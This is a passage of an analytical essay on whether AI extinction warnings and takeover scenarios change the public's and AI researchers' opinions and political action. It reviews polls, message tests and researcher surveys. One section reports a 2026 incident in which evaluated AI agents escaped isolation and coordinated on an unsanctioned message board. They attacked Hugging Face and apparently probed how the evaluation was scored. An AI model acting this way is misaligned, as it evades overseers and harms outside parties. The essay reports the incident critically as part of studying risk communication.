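The largest reported changes come from studies that question people before and after a warning, without a control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people one article or video each. Its *Paper Summary* (2023) reports that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The material included a video of Elon Musk's warnings, a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's fears, and a short Vox article.

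The organisation also asked participants to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. It counted its material as effective for anyone who ranked AI higher afterwards or added AI to the list. By that standard, the material raised awareness in 40% of participants on average, and the most successful item did so in 64%. But the organisation counted people who ranked AI lower afterwards as unchanged. If some participants answer differently each time, this method will show an effect even when there isn't one.

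Asking people directly whether they changed their minds gives even higher figures. In an essay calling for a mass movement on AI safety, Noah Wilson describes a pilot in which people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. Participants in such a study can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, a problem psychologists call a demand effect, and they may not remember exactly how concerned they were before reading.

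AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) shows that much of the change in people's estimates of AI risk might have nothing to do with the message. The research group polled about 570 Americans across four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Participants gave their p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their p(doom) again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. On average, the arguments for AI risk raised p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points.

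One of the eleven arguments was a control. Like the others, it appeared under a line calling it an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and it ranked as the third most compelling. AI Impacts thought it looked a lot like the others overall.

Participants may have changed their answers because they responded to the heading and barely read the text beneath it, or because they guessed that the pollsters wanted a higher number. Either could raise the average. Some may also have been unable to reproduce their first answer, which is hard to do on a slider. Those changes would mostly cancel out in the average but make a great many people look persuaded or dissuaded. So AI Impacts can't attribute the whole 1.3-point increase to the content of its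 arguments, and nobody can tell how much of the Existential Risk Observatory's much larger increase came from the articles and videos.

The control is also limited by its sample size. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people about equally, roughly 45 read each argument and only about 16 of those changed their estimate, which is too few to rank the arguments reliably. In this uncertain ranking, the arguments that raised p(doom) most described ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about hostile new agents, which are the core of a takeover scenario, ranked lower.

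The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. It gave 5% as an example of a chance of extinction that experts consider substantial, but participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. A reader's comment on the post suggests that people simply moved towards the experts' lower number. If so, the argument failed because of its figure, and a warning that relies on famous signatories but gives no figure, like the extinction statement, might work better.

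Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of objections. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, although many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The first poll was small, but it resembled real public debate more than most of the other experiments, which presented warnings without objections.

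### Newcomers and self-described experts

One study measured opinions after a warning and a challenge to it. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke publicly at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes asking questions and raising objections, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

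*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls taken at the start and end of the event. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or lasting disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both polls. Their average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

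The effect depended on how much attendees had already heard about the subject. Among the 15 who had heard a little, the average rose by 12 points and nobody moved down. It rose by 10 points among those with moderate familiarity and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among ten people who rated their familiarity as expert level.

The results from the ten experts are too weak to support premise 3, that takeover scenarios put off the people who build AI. Eight of the ten did not change their answer, and the other two each moved down by the equivalent of one 20-point range, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.25). The question also asked how much people had heard or read about arguments for existential risk, not whether they worked on AI. The experts could therefore have included well-read people from other fields, while a machine-learning engineer who had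 read nothing on the subject would have counted as a newcomer. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate the objections, but the experts could also have had less reason to change their answers because they had heard the whole argument before.

The increase among newcomers is more convincing, but it is weak evidence about the general public. These newcomers had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI may kill everyone. Before the talk, their median estimate was in the 40–60% range, and 93% of the attendees already agreed with the extinction statement. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in a 2023 survey, which asked a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. Forty people answered only the first poll, and if unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the matched sample would exaggerate the change.

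Demand effects are another problem. Attendees answered the same questions again after an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped to alarm them. The polls were anonymous, which helps, but people can want to please a speaker, or to feel that the evening was worthwhile, even if nobody sees their answers.

The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper. As a campaigner, Soares has an interest in finding that the argument persuades people. There is no sign that Soares and Kestin misreported anything, and they describe most of these weaknesses themselves. Selection is a larger worry, because a speaker whose audience was unpersuaded would be less likely to publish the result. The study would be much stronger if independent researchers had polled audiences at a series of talks, along with a comparison group that heard a talk on another topic.

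### Why some people reject the extinction statement

The experiments measured average effects, which explain little about why a warning fails with a particular person. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had already found that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. In 2023 it put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people and asked for their reasons. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) sorted by reason the written comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could count under more than one reason.

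| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection is to the ranking, which people can reject without believing that AI is safe. Many found the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war absurd. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others put climate change first. People younger than the median age were more likely to mention other priorities (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of older people). National polling still shows a similar gap between belief and priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely,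 but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

If these explanations are accurate, campaigners who want to persuade sceptics might do better to drop the comparison with nuclear war than to make the danger sound worse. They might also need to explain why anyone should act before the danger arrives. Many respondents seemed to think it was enough to point out that AI systems at the time could not kill everyone, and one observed that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. That was a more natural response in 2023 than it would be now.

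A takeover scenario like the story about Sable, which copies itself and operates through biological laboratories, could at least address some of the other objections. One respondent did not see why people couldn't just shut off a dangerous computer, and two thought that AI would need a physical body to do harm. The story might also provoke new objections. Only about ten of the 342 people complained of science fiction, but the statement they were judging contains no story, so their responses are weak evidence of how they would react to a three-chapter story.

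Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons for objecting. Someone who dislikes the whole subject may mention climate change because it sounds respectable, and would find another objection if a campaigner answered that one. The comments are most useful as a source of messages to test. For instance, researchers could remove the words "pandemics and nuclear war" from half the copies of the statement and compare levels of agreement.

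### How long a change lasts

All of these experiments measured opinions shortly after people saw the message. The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long the effects lasted in its 2023 study, but noted that about half of such effects persisted in earlier research. A study of persuasion in general, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), suggests that half may be optimistic. Conversations with an AI system moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first, but only 1.9 points remained at a later follow-up. The effect of expert human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

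If the Existential Risk Observatory's increase of 6.8 points faded as much as the AI system's effect did, about one point would remain. This is a rough estimate, because reading a frightening article differs from having a conversation, and a threat to one's life may be more memorable than most subjects. It also assumes that nothing reinforces the warning, but people who read one alarming article about AI will probably see another within days.

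Repeated surveys suggest that more Americans now see AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has periodically asked roughly 300 Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, in a question that doesn't mention AI. The share who named AI was 7% at first, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and later 34%, according to the organisation's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026). The samples come from an online panel and the organisation calls the method rough, so the trend is more informative than any single figure.

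The trend can't show how much the warnings contributed. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that the latest increase came from faster progress in AI and a summer of widely reported incidents involving rogue AI systems. People saw new products, news of real accidents and campaigners' messages at the same time, often in a single article. To separate these causes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive either warnings for several weeks or nothing, then question both groups again months later.

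## From public worry to political action

Premise 2 is that worry about AI leads to action. A worried person can stop at several points before acting. Polls from 2026 show that Americans worry about AI far more than they prioritise it. The evidence is less clear on whether takeover scenarios can lead worried people to give AI higher priority. The most relevant message test compared messages only with each other, and the warnings of September 2026 reached so many people at once that there was no comparison group.

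### Belief, worry and priority

Belief is what a person thinks will happen, worry is how they feel about it, and policy support is agreeing with a measure when a pollster describes it. A person can have all three without ranking AI highly as an issue (salience) or doing anything about it (mobilisation). Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. The vast majority of questions in the database of AI surveys they used were about what people think.

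A nurse might believe there is a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. She finds this worrying when a pollster brings it up, and she wants the government to test AI models for safety. But her rent has risen and her hospital is short of staff, so she names the cost of living and health care as her top issues and votes on those. She has never contacted a legislator about anything. Her answers are consistent, even though she scores high on belief and zero on mobilisation.

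Many Americans seem to be like her. The table combines the May and June 2026 poll of voters that Jain reported with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of adults published that September.

| Measure | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 27% think AI is likely to cause human extinction | Jain |
| Worry | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll |
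| Policy support | 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Salience | 6% put AI among their top two issues | Jain |

More people worry about extinction than expect it, which makes sense because people also worry about house fires without expecting one. Much of the worry is about people misusing AI rather than AI taking over. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own.

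Jain's figures also allow a rough check on whether believing extinction is likely makes voters give AI a higher priority. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, or about 7% of the believers. The other 4% who put AI in their top two must have come from the 73% who did not call extinction likely, and they make up between 5% and 6% of that group. Rounding alone could produce a gap that small. In this poll, then, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority, and most of those who did treat it as a priority must have had other reasons.

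This weakens premise 2 but doesn't refute it. In a top-two question, a voter who ranks AI third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. The poll also can't show what would happen if a campaign made the same voters much more worried.

### Eighteen messages in competition

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tried to find out which messages would make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk.

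They used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each question showed a participant four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling reasons to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times. Across all 1,063 participants, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

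The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, and divide by the number of times they saw it. A message that everyone always picked as best would score 1, and one that everyone always picked as worst would score -1. Here are two invented examples:

| Message | Shown | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
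| A, about jobs | 3,500 | 1,400 | 350 | (1,400 - 350) ÷ 3,500 = 0.30 |
| B, about extinction | 3,500 | 500 | 1,375 | (500 - 1,375) ÷ 3,500 = -0.25 |

An advantage of best-worst scaling is that it forces people to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. The scores also vary little by chance. With 3,500 showings, chance would typically move a score by only about 0.02 in either direction, or slightly more because each person answered repeatedly.

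Messages about jobs ranked first and those about existential risk last. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so their exact wording seemed to matter less. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk performed worst across all demographics, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

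Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly but better than existential risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the scores partly to worries about global security at the time. So participants may have preferred a threat they already understood, rather than objecting to hearing about mass death.

### What a low rank can hide

A low rank in this test doesn't prove that a message has no effect. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores of the 18 messages average zero however persuasive they are as a group. Suppose 1 person in 100 would sign a petition after reading nothing, 6 after reading about extinction, and 9 after reading about any other theme. The extinction messages would come last, even though they multiplied signatures by six. One message would still come first even if none of the 18 persuaded anybody to sign.

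Researchers need a control group to measure an effect. The Oxford dissertation that Johanna summarised had one, and support for a federal AI regulator rose after each of its three articles about catastrophic risk. This result covers only policy support, but it shows that a topic can rank last when messages are compared with each other and still change opinion.

Participants in the Seismic test said which message would make them act but didn't have to sign anything, and people are often poor judges of what will persuade them to act. The test also used few messages. One of the three about mental health, in which a speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Three messages about extinction can't cover everything a campaigner might say about it, and one sentence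 is too short to describe much of a takeover scenario.

An average may also be the wrong measure of mobilisation, which usually depends on a committed minority. A message that 5% of people find overwhelming and everyone else finds silly would have a low average score, but it might bring enough people to a march. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, but they consider those people unusual. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, they sorted respondents into 20 segments to find likely activists. The most promising segments included "World Guardians", who vote and sign petitions more than most people and worry about how AI will affect future generations. But the published message results compare groups such as age bands and Trump voters, not these segments, so they don't show which messages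 would mobilise the people most likely to act.

Job loss was the strongest theme in the message test, but even it may not lead people to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. How much people worried about a theme also didn't match how much it motivated them. In the wider polling that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57% concerned about jobs. Yet loss of control finished at the bottom of the message test.

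### Why extinction might feel remote

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak showing of existential risk: exponential growth bias, the self-reference effect, and terror management theory, which has done badly in replications.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every six months will be about a thousand times its original size after five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same absolute increase every six months would predict only 11 times its original size. Many takeover scenarios depend on AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that readers who don't grasp this kind of growth find such scenarios, including the widely read *AI 2027*, unrealistic and dismiss them.

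The bias is well documented, even among highly educated people who know about it. But it mainly explains why people would disbelieve a scenario, and the quarter of voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction without prioritising AI did believe it. The bias could still matter if it makes those voters think the danger is decades away. It also can't explain every rejection, because some readers doubt that AI progress will keep compounding. That is a disagreement about the facts, and someone who fully understands exponential growth could share it.

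People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which is called the self-reference effect. Parents can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which no one has lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues support this argument with data on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more after news reports about people who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, especially in August 2025, when the case of 16-year-old Adam Raine became public. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

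That rise is the most interesting part of the argument because it connects a particular harm to interest in policy, but it is a single episode. News of a death also makes people search for details of the case, whereas someone can worry about extinction without looking anything up. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and that nobody has directly tested whether these psychological effects apply to messages about AI. The original research on self-reference studied memory rather than politics.

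Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners with an interest in the ranking, because it supports the strategy they recommend. However, they take existential risk seriously and had no obvious reason to want it to finish last. They want to mobilise people over jobs and children, then press for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They admit that such a campaign might stall at age limits for chatbots. In *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling*, Jain (2026) complains that interest groups often write biased questions and withhold findings they dislike. Trippenbach and colleagues did publish their messages, so independent researchers could repeat the test with a control group and a real petition.

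### A break-in makes the danger plausible

A campaign that wants to talk about catastrophe may do better by describing an event than by making a prediction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script, turning a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment, and then discuss it.

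The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies did, naming Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the public learned the full extent of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

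Engagious replaced the three company heads with a simple account of the break-in, and reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect on both conservatives and liberals. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The danger had seemed like conjecture in the first round, but now it seemed real. People brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* without dismissing the risk as fiction.

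The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that AI agents can get around restrictions, coordinate and attack outsiders, but not that they want power or could defeat humanity. A script that moves from the break-in to AI takeover and extinction therefore lacks evidence for its largest steps. Engagious placed the incident after present problems, such as job losses and harm to children, and before future catastrophes. Its story ended with six specific policies, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

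Participants in the first round supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners don't need takeover scenarios to win agreement with these policies, and the scenarios would be worth using only if they made people care more or do more.

Response efficacy was also a problem in the focus groups. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

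These findings are useful for writing a script, but they are weak evidence of cause and effect. Focus groups are small and do not represent the country, and participants hear each other's opinions. Engagious gives no sample sizes or dial scores. It also made other changes between the rounds, replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and openly acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Above all, turning a dial takes almost no effort, so the tests can't show whether the horrified participants took any action afterwards.

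### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's posts were seen by 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a figure CBS News used in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hubinger also called current risks low, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI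 Killing 'All Humans'*.

Within days, Amodei called for companies to slow the development of more capable AI, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. President Trump dismissed the fears. Researchers could not have arranged this test of premise 2, in which insiders told a very large audience that their own product might kill everyone, and their employers largely agreed. However, it tested expert warnings more than takeover scenarios, because the headlines reported a resignation and a probability, with little about how an AI would take over.

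The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a POLITICO poll of 2,064 American adults, taken between 13 and 15 September. In the poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). While 48% said that AI was good enough and developers should pause, 31% wanted development to continue. About half thought the company heads were sincere in their warnings, and 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

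These figures show how worried Americans were after the warnings, but not how much the warnings had changed their level of worry. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, argues that the September news did increase worry. Its earlier figure comes from a different question, in a YouGov survey of October 2025, where 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could call it moderate and also call the outcome unlikely, so the rise from 53% to 63% may have nothing to do with Coxon or Hubinger.

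Polls that repeat the same question over time are more informative, and they suggest less movement. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although that question is not about extinction. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which covers a longer period, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Three years of warnings and AI progress apparently raised concern among liberals but not conservatives, which fits the conservatives' reaction to the company heads in the Engagious tests.

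Support for regulation was also high before Coxon resigned. In a Fox News poll in May, nearly eight in ten voters said federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent, as Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. The September warnings therefore can't explain much of the broad approval of safety rules in later polls. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow the development of powerful AI, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety.

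Some politicians did respond. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime on the day POLITICO published its poll, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally presented their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to the public. The bill would also pause frontier development. They had announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted the bill, though it may have brought it more attention.

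### Did worry become action?

In an essay dated 12 October, SmarterArticles argues that public worry about AI did not lead to a mass political response, even though every condition for one was present. Its most vivid evidence is a march in London, where about 300 people walked from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the organisers, described it as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The essay adds that Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries covered 16 problems, none of which was AI.

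Neither the march nor the Gallup survey can show how people responded to the September warnings. The march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, and in a different country from the polls. Respondents to the Gallup survey could not choose AI because Gallup had not listed it. Jain's finding that only 6% of voters prioritised AI is much better evidence that worry had not made AI a political priority, but that poll also came before September.

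The other reading is that action came late, or through elections. Five weeks is a short time to build a movement, and Americans could vote in November. Voting takes a worried person little extra effort, since many would have gone to the polls anyway. Days before the midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Jain's comparison with abortion supports the idea of a delayed response. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that ending it was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only afterward.

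The midterms support this reading only in part. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and AI was a newly prominent issue. But the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, reported that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. All three are immediate harms, and two were the themes that did best in the Seismic test. The news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so a Democratic victory would have been unsurprising even without warnings about AI.

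Transformer reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while the industry's groups did poorly, and it considered strong legislation much more likely than before. Worry about existential risk may have contributed by attracting donors and volunteers or making candidates more willing to criticise AI companies, even if few voters chose a candidate because of it. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people before and after a warning how they rank AI among political issues, then check whether they donated, contacted a legislator or voted differently.

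Politicians can also act on public worry before anyone protests. A senator who reads that 86% of Americans want independent safety standards may decide that supporting them is politically safe. However, Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine what happens to it. Voters who approve of a bill but wouldn't choose a candidate because of it give legislators little reason to resist lobbyists or a president who opposes it. Trump could veto any strong AI bill the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house.

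## Which arguments AI researchers find convincing

Two small studies have recorded how researchers reacted to competing texts about AI risk. Neither found that vivid writing did any harm, and researchers liked a calm philosophical talk least. These results do not support the first half of premise 3, that takeover scenarios repel practitioners.

### What researchers already believe

Most researchers don't think extinction is out of the question, so they are less likely to recoil from talk of it than if they did. AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016, and the 2023 wave is the latest with published results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 authors who took part in that wave.

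The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean, which Kestin and Soares give as 16.2%, was much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority.

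The survey also contains a small experiment on framing, because AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One asked about AI advances in general, another added a time limit of a hundred years, and the third named a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI, which is the core of a takeover scenario. Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, since it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the median answer to that version was 10%, compared with 5% for the other two. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the real gap may be smaller, but mentioning loss of control clearly didn't make researchers dismiss the question.

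Researchers quitting when they reached the questions about extinction would be a more direct sign of repulsion. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 continued to the end. Payment gave them a reason to finish, so some may have stayed despite being annoyed.

Others never started the survey. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich declined because of its emphasis on existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, but doubts that the share was that high.

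Even that many refusals would hardly change the result. About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond, so the objectors would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered 0% and the other non-respondents resembled the participants, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. Grace reports that the answer at that point was still 5%.

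The median p(doom) has been at least 5% in every published wave of the AI Impacts survey. The 2022 wave came before ChatGPT's launch and the extinction statement, and the 2023 wave came after both, yet Grace describes their answers on existential risk as similar. The warnings of early 2023 therefore apparently neither persuaded a large share of researchers nor lowered their estimates. However, the comparison is less exact because AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. A researcher could also keep the same p(doom) while becoming less willing to work with people who talk about it.

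Researchers appear less focused on extinction when nobody mentions it first. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers did not fit the picture of a field fixated on existential threats. The survey, run in the summer of 2024, also found that 54% of researchers expected AI to bring more benefits than risks and 9% expected more risks (Tech Brew, 2025).

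These results are compatible with the AI Impacts survey. A researcher can assign a 5% probability to extinction, expect AI to do more good than harm, and worry most about misinformation, just as many voters believe AI is dangerous without making it a priority. The London survey is also less representative, since only 4% of the people invited responded, compared with 15% for AI Impacts.

Researchers usually already consider it possible that AI could kill everyone. They may still object if a campaigner calls this likely or imminent, or puts it ahead of everything else.

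### Eight introductions for 28 researchers

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran the first test of safety messages on researchers. The preference for technical material that Field cites comes from this pilot, not from Gates's roughly 100 interviews. Gates and Burns chose authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences and asked them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

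*More Is Different for AI*, a blog series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first on all three measures. Gates's talk about researchers' views of AI risk and Sam Bowman's essay for fellow language researchers came next, followed by John Schulman's discussion of common arguments about alignment and Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning ranked near the bottom. Joe Carlsmith's talk, in which he argued that power-seeking AI is an existential risk, came last.

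Gates and Burns noted that people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, liked some of the least popular items. In their written complaints, the researchers said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, disliked philosophical approaches, and preferred realism and empirical evidence to speculation. Some also disliked the focus on existential risk or the emphasis on fears.

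Readers quickly questioned whether these results support technical framing. Gates and Burns asked whether researchers liked each text and agreed with it, but not whether it changed their minds. A text can score well on both by telling people what they already think. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, and one commenter observed that an article on an unrelated subject could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy the posts and continue their career as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field of research.

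Gates's talk was entirely about alignment and existential risk, yet it shared second place, which makes the ranking harder to explain by conclusions alone. The talk may have done well because it reported what other machine-learning researchers thought and addressed their objections. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey, so some may have been polite, although Gates found them quite willing to criticise.

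The authors' standing could also explain some of the ranking. Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman were established machine-learning researchers, while Carlsmith is a philosopher. Researchers may be more likely to call a claim interesting rather than speculative when it comes from a respected colleague. Gates was not an AI researcher, so standing can't explain the whole ranking. One commenter proposed testing this by keeping the texts and swapping the authors' names, but Gates doubted that they would have the money or access to enough researchers.

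The study also had practical weaknesses. The same people went through all eight items in a set order, so their view of one may have affected their view of the next. The items ranged from short essays to a 48-minute video.

The main problem for premise 3 is that the pilot included no takeover story. Carlsmith's argument proceeds step by step, with no villain, pandemic or final battle. If researchers disliked the argument because it was philosophical, a calmer tone would not have helped, and campaigners can't use its low rating as evidence that drama repels people.

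### A vivid scenario and a news article

Field's survey assigned participants at random to different readings, one of which was a vivid text. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as “Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated”, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each then read one of four excerpts and rated the same statements again:

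- *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, explains the fear that a machine will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want.
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which concentrates on technologies other than AI.
- *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presents a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future.
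- A *WIRED* news article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence (AGI). Field used it as the baseline.

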